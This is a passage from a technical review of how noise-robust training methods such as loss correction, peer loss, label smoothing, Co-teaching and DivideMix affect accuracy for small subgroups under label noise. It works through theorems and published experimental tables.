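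The comparison sorts sub-populations by their accuracy under ordinary training, which is only a rough guide to their size. With a size ratio of 100, most of the weak sub-populations are probably small, but some small ones may be easy to recognise and some large ones hard. CIFAR-100 also has only 100 test images for each narrow class, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Some sub-populations that did well in one training run will have been lucky, and would tend to do worse in the next run under any method. This could explain a little of the harm that peer loss appears to do to strong sub-populations, but it can't explain the collapse of weak ones under label smoothing, because chance would tend to raise their accuracy.

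These sub-populations also differ from demographic groups in that each belongs to a single class. Every beaver is an aquatic mammal, so a model that stops predicting "aquatic mammal" gets all the beavers wrong. Women in a medical dataset include patients with and without heart attacks, so a model that predicts one class too rarely would still be right about many women. Label smoothing might therefore not bring a demographic group's accuracy so close to zero.

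The overall averages give no hint of these opposite effects. Wei and colleagues ran a separate set of tests in which the classes themselves were the sub-populations. The results with uniform noise and a size ratio of 100 were as follows:

| Dataset and noise rate | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 61.8% | 65.7% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 36.4% | 31.0% | 33.1% |
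| CIFAR-100, 20% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 4.8% | 19.4% | 17.3% |

These accuracies come from test sets with the same number of images in each class, so the large classes don't dominate the average. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, both methods beat ordinary training by 2 or 3 points. A researcher who saw only those figures would probably judge the methods about equally good for all groups.

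The table also shows that noise-aware training can do worse on average than ordinary training when groups are very unequal in size. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, peer loss was only 1 point behind ordinary training when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest, but 20 points behind when it was 100 times the size. This may be because peer loss needs a well-chosen weight when classes are unequal. Wei and colleagues report the best accuracy each method reached during training. Without clean labels, a developer would have trouble knowing when to stop training to reach it.

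In another experiment, with 20% of labels wrong, Wei and colleagues removed one of the smallest sub-populations from the training data, retrained the model, and recorded how accuracy changed in every sub-population. The changes varied more with noisy labels than with clean ones under ordinary training, forward correction, label smoothing and peer loss. Wei and colleagues interpret this as evidence that small sub-populations have more influence when labels are noisy. It could also mean that noisy training varies more from run to run, regardless of which examples are removed. Either way, a single training run is weak evidence about a small group. In response to their finding, they propose a penalty on accuracy gaps, which, unlike the methods they tested, uses a division into sub-populations during training.

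### A test in which most gaps shrink

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, report some of the most detailed group results for a noise-aware method. LiLAW weights each training example using the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label and the highest probability that it assigns to any label. An example is easy if the two are equal and high, and hard if the model gives a high probability to a different label, in which case the recorded label may be wrong. Three parameters determine how much weight easy, moderate and hard examples get. Throughout training, the method updates these parameters using a held-out set, which may itself contain wrong labels.

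To compare groups, Moturu and colleagues trained a small neural network with and without LiLAW on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. LiLAW raised overall accuracy on the 9,769-person test set from 85.4% to 85.7%. Each gap below is a group's rate minus the reference group's rate, in percentage points. The reference groups are men for sex, White people for race and people aged 45 to 54 for age.

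| Group | People tested | True positive rate gap, without → with LiLAW | Accuracy gap, without → with LiLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3,232 | −5.2 → −2.5 | +11.4 → +11.3 |
| Black | 968 | −7.4 → −7.4 | +7.2 → +6.6 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 331 | −3.1 → −1.8 | −5.6 → −4.4 |
| American Indian | 94 | +2.9 → −11.4 | +5.7 → +4.3 |
| Aged 24 or under | 1,658 | −33.0 → −32.0 | +21.1 → +20.8 |
| Aged 65 or over | 407 | −14.0 → −10.6 | +8.1 → +8.1 |

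Moturu and colleagues compared ten groups with their reference groups. The gap in true positive rates shrank for seven of them and the gap in accuracy shrank for nine, usually by a small amount. But the gap in precision, the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000 who actually earned that much, grew for eight of the ten. For Black people, it grew from 4.7 to 8.1 points.

The large change for American Indians is probably due to chance, because the group is small. If high earners are as common in this group as in the whole test set, it includes about 23 of them, and changing the predictions for three would move the group's true positive rate by 13 points.

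The improvement for women is larger than most and covers far more people, but part of it reflects worse results for men. The true positive rate for the whole test set fell from 61.0% to 60.9% while the gap between women and men narrowed by 2.8 points, so the rate must have risen for women and fallen for men.

The accuracy gaps are even easier to misread, because the reference group had the lower accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons. This is largely because high earners are rarer in the other groups, so a model that predicts low incomes is usually right about people in those groups. When LiLAW narrowed these gaps, it did so mostly by improving accuracy more in the reference group. Accuracy rose slightly more for men than for women, and more for White people than for Black people. The same results can therefore support both the claim that a noise-aware method makes groups more equal and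 the claim that it helps the majority more.

A bigger limitation is that Moturu and colleagues describe no added label noise in this experiment. They treat the recorded incomes as correct, so the only label noise behind the gaps under ordinary training is any error already in the census. The results show that a noise-aware method needn't widen gaps on ordinary data, but they can't show that LiLAW removed a noise-induced gap, because the experiment didn't measure one. Moturu and colleagues also offer a proof that LiLAW can narrow gaps, but it assumes the point at issue, that error rates improve at least as much in the disadvantaged group as in the reference group.

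### Worst-group accuracy at rising noise rates

Tests on two image datasets come closer to measuring how much damage remains. Waterbirds contains images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land, and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can do well on average by using the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men.

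Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped up to 30% of the training labels in both datasets at the same rate in every group. One of the methods they tested was KNN-RAD, which Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. KNN-RAD replaces each label with the majority label among the most similar examples. It then retrains the last layer of a network, giving extra weight to examples that a simpler model gets wrong, since many of these should belong to minorities. Jo and colleagues also tested Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss and isn't designed for noisy labels, and their own method, POTER. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

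| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

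Group DRO uses group labels in training but still lost more than 34 points of worst-group accuracy on each dataset, because it gives more weight to high losses, which wrong labels also produce. KNN-RAD, which is designed for noisy labels, lost much less, but its worst-group accuracy still fell by 22 points on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA with 30% added noise.

KNN-RAD had higher worst-group accuracy with 30% noise than ordinary training had on the original labels (62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA). Most of this advantage must come from the extra weight on minority examples, which helps whether or not labels are wrong, so comparing the two methods would overstate how much label-noise damage KNN-RAD repairs. Jo and colleagues don't list ordinary training at the higher noise rates, and they give only worst-group accuracy there. Some of the loss would have occurred in every group, so the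 gap caused by noise may be smaller than 22 and 14 points.

The results also depend on which stage of training uses noisy labels. Stromberg and colleagues assume that the original network learned from clean labels and that only the retraining data are noisy. To defend this assumption, they cite evidence that the features a network learns are fairly robust to label noise. Jo and colleagues report that KNN-RAD's gains become much smaller when wrong labels are present throughout training, which is the more common situation for a developer with one noisy dataset.

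POTER lost the least, under 6 points on Waterbirds. On CelebA it lost 12 points, almost as many as KNN-RAD, and it led there mostly because it started higher. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes another method whose worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, even with up to 40% of the labels corrupted in its held-out set. That method effectively removed mislabeled minority examples from training by giving them almost no weight. Both methods choose their weights using a smaller dataset with group labels and carefully checked class labels, which the standard noise-aware methods don't have.

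## Why small groups gain less from loss correction

A wrong label does less harm when the training data contain many similar examples with correct labels to outweigh it. This could explain why noise-aware methods seem to work less well for small groups even when all groups have the same noise rate. Liu developed the idea into theorems about loss correction, peer loss and label smoothing, which are stated in terms of how often each type of example appears rather than in terms of groups.

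### Three labels for one type of example

In Liu's model, examples fall into distinct types, and all examples of a type have the same true class. A type that appears l times in the training data has l recorded labels, each independently wrong with probability e. For example, a type with l = 5 might be five similar photographs of cats, each labeled by a different annotator.

Suppose a share p of the l labels is wrong. By Liu's definition, a model memorises the labels if it predicts each class with a probability equal to that class's share of the labels. If the model draws its prediction at random from these probabilities, its error on this type is p.

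Loss correction steers the model towards a different value. Assume that the noise is symmetric, so that both classes have the same error rate e. If the model gives the wrong class a probability of q, the share of wrong labels it leads us to expect is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. Setting this equal to p and solving gives

q = (p − e)/(1 − 2e).

A model that fits the corrected loss perfectly has error q instead of p. The formula can give values below 0 or above 1, which Liu replaces with 0 and 1. Forward correction doesn't need this rule because its predictions are always probabilities. A flexible model trained this way ends up at the same values.

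With 30% noise and a type that appears three times, there are four possible cases:

| Wrong labels | Probability | Error when memorising | Formula for q | Error with loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.343 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.441 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.189 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.027 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

Loss correction exaggerates whatever most of the labels indicate. It removes three-quarters of the error if one label is wrong, but increases the error if two are wrong. On average, the error falls from 0.300 to 0.237, so the correction is still worth using, but most of the error remains.

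The values in the "formula" column average exactly zero, as expected from the proof that loss correction is unbiased. But that average depends on the −0.75 in the first row to offset the errors in the other rows, and a model's actual error rate cannot be negative.

### The chance of a wrong majority

If at least one label is wrong, loss correction beats memorising whenever most of the labels are right. Liu shows that the probability of a correct majority is at least

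1 − exp(−2l(1/2 − e)²).

With 30% noise, this bound is 21% for l = 3 and 86% for l = 25, and it reaches 95% at l = 38. The exact probabilities are higher, at 78.4% for l = 3 and 98.3% for l = 25.

Loss correction does worse than memorising if most of the labels are wrong but not all of them. The probability of a wrong majority is

Σ C(l, k) eᵏ(1 − e)ˡ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than l/2,

where k is the number of wrong labels and C(l, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of l. This comes to 21.6% for l = 3 and about 1.7% for l = 25. Liu gives a simpler lower bound, exp(−lD)/√(2l), where D measures how much a coin with probability e of heads differs from a fair coin. It is useful for showing how fast the risk falls as l grows, but it isn't reliable for small l. For l = 3 it gives 31%, which is more than the exact probability.

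Loss correction changes nothing for types that appear only once or twice. A single label makes p either 0 or 1, and q equals p after the cut-off. If two labels disagree, p and q are both one half.

Liu states the theorems for unequal error rates too, but one step of the proof is valid only if the rates are equal. In general, the tipping point is b/(a + b), where a and b are again the error rates for true positives and true negatives. Correction helps a true positive if the share of positive labels for its type is above this point. At the rounded Edinburgh rates for women, with half of heart attacks missed and no false positives, the tipping point is zero, so correction never makes the error worse. It still helps rare types less. If the test missed cases at random, the average error on women with heart attacks would fall from 50% to 25% for types that appear three times, and to 8% for types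 that appear 25 times.

### Peer loss

Peer loss pushes the model further than loss correction does. Liu cites a proof that a model must predict one class with near certainty to minimise it. The model picks the class that is more common among the l labels than in the dataset as a whole. If r is the share of the population whose true class is the other one, Liu's argument implies that the model picks the right class with a probability of at least

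1 − exp(−2l·r²(1 − a − b)²).

(The published formula has part of the exponent upside down.) If the two classes are equally common and the noise is symmetric, this is the same as the bound for loss correction, and the model always picks the majority label. The average errors with 30% noise are then as follows:

| Times the type appears | Memorising | Loss correction | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
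| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 23.7% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 20.7% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 30.0% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| 25 | 30.0% | 9.2% | 1.7% |

Suppose that everyone in the majority group belongs to a type that appears 25 times, and everyone in the minority group to a type that appears three times. A model that memorises the labels has a 30% error in both groups, so there is no gap. Loss correction and peer loss both lower the average error in each group, but they lower it less for the minority. Loss correction creates a noise-induced gap of more than 14 percentage points, and peer loss creates one of about 20.

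A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would probably be pleased with this result, because the errors that lower overall accuracy most are also the easiest to repair. Liu shows that memorising the wrong labels of a frequent type lowers overall accuracy more than memorising those of a rare one, because frequent types make up more of the future cases.

These gaps depend on the assumption that the model draws its predictions at random. Most classifiers instead predict the most probable class. With equally common classes and symmetric noise, memorising, loss correction and peer loss would then all predict the majority label and have the errors in the peer loss column. Ordinary training would already have a gap of about 20 points between the two groups, and the noise-aware methods would remove none of it. So loss correction either widens the gap or leaves it unchanged, depending on how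 the model turns probabilities into predictions.

Peer loss behaves differently if one class is rare. Suppose 10% of people are truly positive and the noise rate is 30%, so that about 34% of all recorded labels are positive. For a type that appears 25 times, the model predicts "positive" if nine or more of its labels are positive. This happens to 32% of truly negative types, while truly positive types almost always get the right prediction. Peer loss therefore favours rare classes at the expense of common ones unless Liu and Guo's adjustable weight is chosen well. This may partly explain why peer loss tended to harm the stronger sub-populations in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, where each sub-population belonged to a single class.

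### Label smoothing as insurance

Label smoothing moves predictions the other way, towards an even split. If α is the share of each label's weight that it spreads over the two classes, a model that memorises the smoothed labels has an error of

(1 − α)p + α/2.

Label smoothing with α = 0.2 gives an error of 0.633 when two of three labels are wrong, compared with 0.667 for memorising and 0.917 for loss correction. When one label is wrong, smoothing gives 0.367, memorising 0.333 and loss correction 0.083. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves that, under symmetric noise, loss correction is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative α of 2e/(2e − 1). With 30% noise, α is −1.5, and the smoothing formula becomes (p − 0.3)/0.4, the formula for loss correction.

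Liu describes smoothing as the safer method for rare examples, because the model still gives the true class some probability even if the only label is wrong. But with α = 0.2 and 30% noise, smoothing raises the average error from 30% to 34%, regardless of how often the type of example appears. It beats memorising on average only if more than half of the labels are wrong. Smoothing is therefore most useful where a confident mistake is much worse than an uncertain one, for example if a doctor would order another test for a patient whose risk score is close to a half.

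Wei and colleagues observed that weak sub-populations collapsed under smoothing, which doesn't fit the idea that smoothing protects rare examples. Competition between a rare class and many common ones may have caused the collapse. Liu's theorems don't cover such competition because they treat each type separately and have only two classes.

### Why a model has to memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why stopping a model from memorising any labels, in order to stop it memorising wrong ones, would reduce its accuracy. Feldman's theory, on which Liu builds, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Many subpopulations are so rare that the training data contain only one example of them. An algorithm can't distinguish an outlier from the only example of a subpopulation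 that will appear again, so it has to fit the label in either case.

Feldman considers 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples would be the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that failed to fit these examples would have an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error of roughly 15%.

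Wrong labels reduce the benefit of fitting single examples but don't eliminate it. Feldman's extension to noisy data multiplies the benefit of fitting such an example by the probability that its recorded label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. With two equally common classes and 30% noise, this difference is 0.4. The recorded label is still the best available guess, so the algorithm should fit it, even though the label will be wrong 30% of the time.

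In Feldman's definition, which differs from Liu's, a label is memorised if the model predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to predict it after training on only the rest of the data. A wrong label in a well-populated subpopulation need not be memorised, because the model can learn the correct label from the other examples there. Limiting memorisation could therefore improve accuracy on common subpopulations while reducing it on rare ones. Feldman offers this as an explanation of why, in experiments, privacy protection and model compression reduced accuracy more for small subgroups than for large ones.

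This depends on how many one-off examples a dataset contains and how much they differ from the rest. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical datasets.

### How much more data noisy labels require

Small groups are also at a disadvantage in a more conventional analysis, which doesn't assume that the model memorises anything. Let the loss be 1 if a prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. With symmetric noise, as van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, show, the corrected loss is

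(loss − e)/(1 − 2e),

where "loss" is now measured against the recorded label. With 30% noise, the denominator is 0.4. The corrected loss is −0.75 if the prediction matches the recorded label and 1.75 if it doesn't, so its range is 2.5 times as wide as that of the ordinary loss. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes about 6 times as much data (2.5² = 6.25) to make up for the wider range.

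Even for a model that makes no mistakes, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of more than 11 points in a group of 100 people and about 1 point in a group of 10,000.

The factor of 2.5 is the same for both groups, but it widens the difference between their sampling errors. A group one-ninth the size of another has about three times the sampling error. If clean labels gave sampling errors of 1 point in the large group and 3 points in the small one, noisy labels would raise them to 2.5 and 7.5 points, and the difference would grow from 2 points to 5.

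Some of this comes from the label noise itself, which destroys information. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm, and with 30% noise, the bound for n noisy labels equals the bound for 0.4n clean labels. By this measure, every method needs at least 2.5 times as much data as it would with clean labels. With symmetric noise and this simple loss, the correction only shifts and rescales the loss, so it ranks models in the same order as the uncorrected loss and would select the same one. The correction does more than this under cross-entropy, where a few examples with large corrected losses can strongly influence training.

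A developer can limit this influence by correcting less. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the transition matrix with the identity matrix, which represents perfect labels, before inverting it. An equal mixture would treat 30% noise as 15%. In the three-label case, the error would then be 0.262 with one wrong label and 0.738 with two, instead of 0.083 and 0.917. But the average error would be 0.282, so most of the benefit of correction would be lost.

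Collecting several labels for each rare example would address the cause. Liu recommends this because dropping rare examples would harm the model. If three annotators labelled each example independently and the developer kept the majority label, 30% noise would fall to 21.6%. The factor of 1/(1 − a − b) would fall from 2.5 to about 1.8, so the developer would need about 3 times as many examples as with clean labels, instead of 6. The same factor appears in the error bounds of *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), a paper on learning from several noisy labels per example.

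### From rare examples to small groups

Liu warns that the theorems are especially worrying if the rare examples come from a historically disadvantaged population. But a small group needn't consist of rare examples. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients from a small ethnic group, nearly all of whom fit one of five patterns of symptoms. Each pattern then appears about 100 times, and loss correction should work well. Among 50,000 patients from the majority, some will have a combination of symptoms that appears only once, and correction won't help them.

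The types that matter also depend on how the algorithm represents the data. Feldman points out that they may not match any category people would recognise. *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier version of the paper on label smoothing and peer loss in small sub-populations. It mentions gender as a possible way to divide the data, but its experiments use image classes and clusters of similar images.

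Similar examples can also come from another group. If a disease looks much the same in men and women, the labels of male patients help the model classify female patients. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, tested such a case with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colours served as two groups of equal size. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. When they trained a separate network for each colour, the groups had very different test errors. The difference was much smaller when they trained one network on both, probably because the better labels of the red digits also helped it classify the green ones.

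This experiment is about as favourable to sharing as possible, since colour was unrelated to a digit's shape or correct label. Subramonian and colleagues also developed a theory of linear models in which some features vary only in the minority and carry no useful information. A gap in test error can then remain however large the model is. They used no noise-aware training in either analysis, so the results help show when a small group lacks useful labels, but not how much loss correction would help.

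Sharing might sometimes spread errors too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features. If so, a memorised wrong label could cause errors on other types of example, which can't happen in Liu's model.

The theorems also assume that the labels of similar examples are wrong independently. The Edinburgh errors were not independent, because the standard test missed every heart attack below its troponin threshold. More data can't solve this problem, because a hundred more women with heart attacks below that threshold would add a hundred more wrong labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) cites a lower bound by Im and Grigas showing that, under a more general kind of noise, some error remains in the worst case even with unlimited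 data.

The comparison with memorising is relevant only if networks do memorise. Liu shows that they can, both in a simulation with two classes of points and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, but doesn't measure how the benefit of loss correction changes with l. A network may memorise much less if its training stops early.

Wei and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they tried negative label smoothing, a family of methods that includes loss correction when noise is symmetric. With uniform noise and a largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, its average accuracy was within half a percentage point of ordinary training in all four comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, it was 61.5%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary training. This fits the prediction that loss correction changes little when a classifier picks the most probable class. But the evidence is weak, because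 their smoothing rate may not be the one that matches loss correction, and an average over classes could hide gains in some and losses in others.

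## Discarding or relabelling high-loss examples

Loss correction, peer loss and label smoothing all train on every recorded label. Sample selection is meant to exclude wrong labels, which it usually identifies by their high loss. But a high loss only means that the model gives the recorded label a low probability, which can happen when the label is wrong or when the label is right and the model is wrong.

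In Waterbirds, a mislabelled image and a correctly labelled image from a minority group can have the same loss. Suppose a network relies on the background and gives every bird on land a 5% chance of being a waterbird. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" then has a cross-entropy loss of about 3, and so does a correctly labelled waterbird on land. The losses could separate them only once the network recognised waterbirds on land, which it is unlikely to learn if training excludes those images.

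Noise-aware methods generally treat high-loss examples as mislabelled and reduce their influence, whereas many methods for helping groups on which a model performs poorly treat the same examples as minority examples and give them more influence.

### How Co-teaching selects examples

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks that have the same design but different random starting weights. The networks go through the data in batches of 128 images. For each batch:

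1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each network picks the share R of the batch on which its loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its weights using the examples that the other network picked.

The share R falls during the first ten passes through the data. If ε is the noise rate and T is the number of the pass, then

R = 1 − ε × min(T/10, 1).

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the networks train on 90% of each batch in the fifth pass and on 80% from the tenth onwards. Han and colleagues assume that the developer knows the noise rate or can estimate it from validation data. The method can start with nearly all the data because networks memorise wrong labels only later in training.

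A single network that selected its own training data would tend to reinforce its own mistakes. Two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's, but not the ones they share. Both networks will probably have high losses on a group that is rare in the data.

On handwritten digits with 50% uniform noise, Co-teaching reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training. Han and colleagues also measured "label precision", the share of selected labels that are correct. Neither accuracy nor label precision measures how many correct labels the method discards, or which groups those labels come from.

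### What selection can cost a small group

Consider an invented dataset of 900 majority and 100 minority examples, with 20% of the labels wrong in each group. Selection drops the 200 examples with the highest losses:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before selection | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong labels before selection | 180 | 20 |
| Correct labels dropped | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong labels dropped | 150 | 15 |
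| Correct labels kept | 720 | 45 |
| Wrong labels kept | 30 | 5 |
| Noise rate among kept labels | 4% | 10% |

Label precision rises from 80% to almost 96%, and the noise rate falls in both groups, but the minority loses 44% of its correct labels while the majority loses none. The method drops a fixed number of examples, so each correct label it drops leaves a wrong one in the data.

The minority now has cleaner labels but only half as many. The sampling-error argument for loss correction gives a rough way to compare these two effects. With symmetric noise at rate e, n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. By this measure, selection raises the majority's data from the equivalent of 324 clean labels to 635, and lowers the minority's from 36 to 32.

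This calculation may understate the harm, because it treats the 45 correct minority examples that remain as typical of their group. They have the lowest losses, so they are probably the most similar to the majority. But Co-teaching selects examples again in every batch, so a minority example that it drops in the tenth pass can return in the fiftieth if the networks have since learned something relevant from other examples. The result also depends on the invented split of the dropped labels. If both groups were equally easy to learn, selection would drop about the same share of correct labels from each.

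### How DivideMix replaces labels

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, keep the suspect examples and discard only their labels. Their method also trains two networks:

1. Both networks first train on all the data in the ordinary way, for 10 passes on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Before each later pass, the method fits two bell curves to each network's losses, one for low losses and one for high losses. It then computes w, the probability that an example belongs to the low-loss curve.
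3. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest lose them. Each network trains on the division that comes from the other network's losses.
4. The method blends each remaining label with the network's own prediction, giving the label a weight of w and the prediction a weight of 1 − w.
5. Each example without a label gets a pseudo-label, which is the average of both networks' predictions on randomly altered copies of the image.
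6. The method sharpens all these labels towards the most probable class and trains on them with MixMatch, an existing technique for learning from partly labelled data.

DivideMix doesn't require the noise rate as an input, because the two curves it fits to the losses determine how many labels it discards. But two curves allow for only two kinds of example, so correctly labelled minority examples with fairly high losses may be treated as mislabelled.

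A mistake of this kind can do more harm here than in Co-teaching, which only ignores the example. Suppose there are two classes and the networks give the true class of a minority example a probability of 30%. Sharpening squares both probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the true class's probability to 16%. The networks then train towards the wrong class on an example whose original label was correct.

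If DivideMix picked out the same 200 examples from the invented dataset, it would relabel 50 minority examples. If the networks' top prediction were right for 60% of them, 20 would get a wrong label. Together with the 5 wrong labels that DivideMix missed, these would raise the minority's noise rate from 20% to 25%. The networks would have to be right about more than 70% of the relabelled minority examples to lower it. If they were right about 95% of the relabelled majority examples, the majority's noise rate would fall from 20% to about 4%.

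Li and colleagues use two networks in DivideMix because such errors can reinforce themselves. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that DivideMix divides the data only once per pass, so the effects of a wrong division build up until the next one. SemiNLL instead divides each batch separately and updates the networks straight afterwards. This corrects mistakes sooner, but still relies on the loss to find them.

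### Who gains from pseudo-labels

*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) studies pseudo-labels in semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few correct labels and many unlabelled examples. It treats pseudo-labels as noisy labels that the model produces. A group's noise rate is then the model's error rate on that group, so a group that the model classifies poorly gets worse labels.

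Their theory covers a simple procedure: train a model on the labelled examples, use it to label the rest, and train again on all N examples. If N_U of them had no label, the final error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

baseline error × N_U/N + label uncertainty + √(2 ln(4/δ)/N).

The baseline error is the first model's error. The label uncertainty is negligible if the method sharpens the pseudo-labels. Unlabelled data help by shrinking the last term but do harm through the first term.

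To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues define the benefit ratio:

(accuracy with pseudo-labels − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with all true labels − baseline accuracy).

A ratio of 1 means pseudo-labels worked as well as true labels would have, and a negative ratio means they did harm. The error bounds suggest that the ratio is roughly 1 − (baseline error × N_U/N)/Δ, where Δ is how much the square-root term falls when the number of examples grows from the labelled ones to all N. For a group with 100 labelled examples out of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 0.27. A baseline error of 10% gives a ratio of 0.63, and a baseline error of 30% gives −0.11. These figures compare upper limits on the error, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

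The experiments used three semi-supervised methods, including MixMatch, on images and text. Most experiments gave every sub-population the same number of examples, so differences in size can't explain their results. Sub-populations with higher baseline accuracy tended to have a higher benefit ratio. The ratio was close to zero for some sub-populations with low baseline accuracy and negative for others. Another test used CIFAR-10, with 20 labelled examples for each of five classes and 10 for each of the other five. Adding unlabelled data lowered accuracy on two classes with MixMatch and on four with another method, UDA.

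Zhu and colleagues also used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. The benefit ratios below are for comments that mention different racial groups. The balanced version gives the groups equal weight in training and has twice as many labels:

| Group mentioned | Toxic, 400 labels | Harmless, 400 labels | Toxic, 800 labels, balanced | Harmless, 800 labels, balanced |
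|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 25% | 27% | 13% | 4% |
| Black | 22% | −8% | 25% | 11% |
| Latino | 28% | −14% | 8% | 17% |
| White | −10% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

With 400 labels, the model got better at recognising toxic comments that mention Black or Latino people but wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. For comments that mention White people, it got worse at recognising toxic ones but wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Balancing and extra labels removed all the negative benefit ratios. Individual figures may be unreliable, because a benefit ratio can swing widely when true labels would add little accuracy.

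The accuracy gap can narrow even when the weaker group has the lower benefit ratio. Suppose true labels would raise a weak group's accuracy from 50% to 90% and a strong group's from 80% to 95%. With benefit ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, the groups reach 70% and 92%. The strong group gets a larger share of its possible gain, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. Zhu and colleagues found that some weak classes gained, and they suggest that relabelling the data in every pass makes the effect milder than their theory predicts.

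The findings are most relevant to DivideMix, which uses MixMatch, and to the other methods in the SemiNLL framework, which combine sample selection with semi-supervised learning. Older methods that replace recorded labels with the model's predictions, or blend the two, have a similar component, but co-teaching, loss correction and robust losses don't. Zhu and colleagues started from correct labels, whereas the labels that DivideMix keeps may still be wrong, and may be wrong more often in a minority subgroup. Their experiments therefore make it plausible that DivideMix helps some subgroups more than others, but they did not measure this.

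### Giving high-loss examples more weight

Methods that aim to raise worst-group accuracy often give more weight to the high-loss examples that sample selection discards. JTT ("just train twice") trains a model, makes extra copies of the examples it misclassifies, and trains again. AFR retrains the last layer of a network with more weight on examples the network predicted poorly. RAD (the second stage of KNN-RAD) and a similar method, SELF, also retrain the last layer, using misclassified examples.

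This works well with clean labels. In Waterbirds, a model that relies entirely on the background misclassifies all 240 minority images and none of the 4,555 majority images. If 30% of the labels are flipped, its predictions differ from the labels of about 1,367 mislabelled majority images and 168 correctly labelled minority images. The other 72 minority images have wrong labels that match the background, so the predictions for them appear correct. The minority then accounts for 11% of the apparent errors, compared with 100% when the labels are clean.

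Stromberg and colleagues measured how worst-group accuracy changes when only the retraining data are noisy. With 30% noise on Waterbirds, it fell from 91.2% to 19.5% for RAD and from 92.8% to 0.7% for SELF, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. SELF retrains only on the errors with the highest losses, nearly all of which are probably mislabelled, so the model seems to have learned to swap the two classes.

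A robust loss doesn't solve the problem. Stromberg and colleagues used one in the first stage of RAD, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA still fell from 79.3% to 46.5% with 20% label noise. When a model doesn't fit the wrong labels, its predictions differ from them, and RAD gives extra weight to every example whose label differs from the model's prediction.

Jo and colleagues applied uniform noise to the whole training set. The table adds three methods to the earlier comparison of Group DRO, KNN-RAD and POTER, and gives worst-group accuracy with no added noise and with 30% added noise. The figures for JTT and END come from a 2022 paper by Oh and colleagues, who developed END.

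| Method | What gets more weight | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Groups with a high loss | 90.6% → 52.2% | 89.3% → 54.8% |
| JTT | Misclassified examples | 84.6% → 2.7% | 82.2% → 15.1% |
| AFR | Examples with a high loss | 88.3% → 52.9% | 80.9% → 58.8% |
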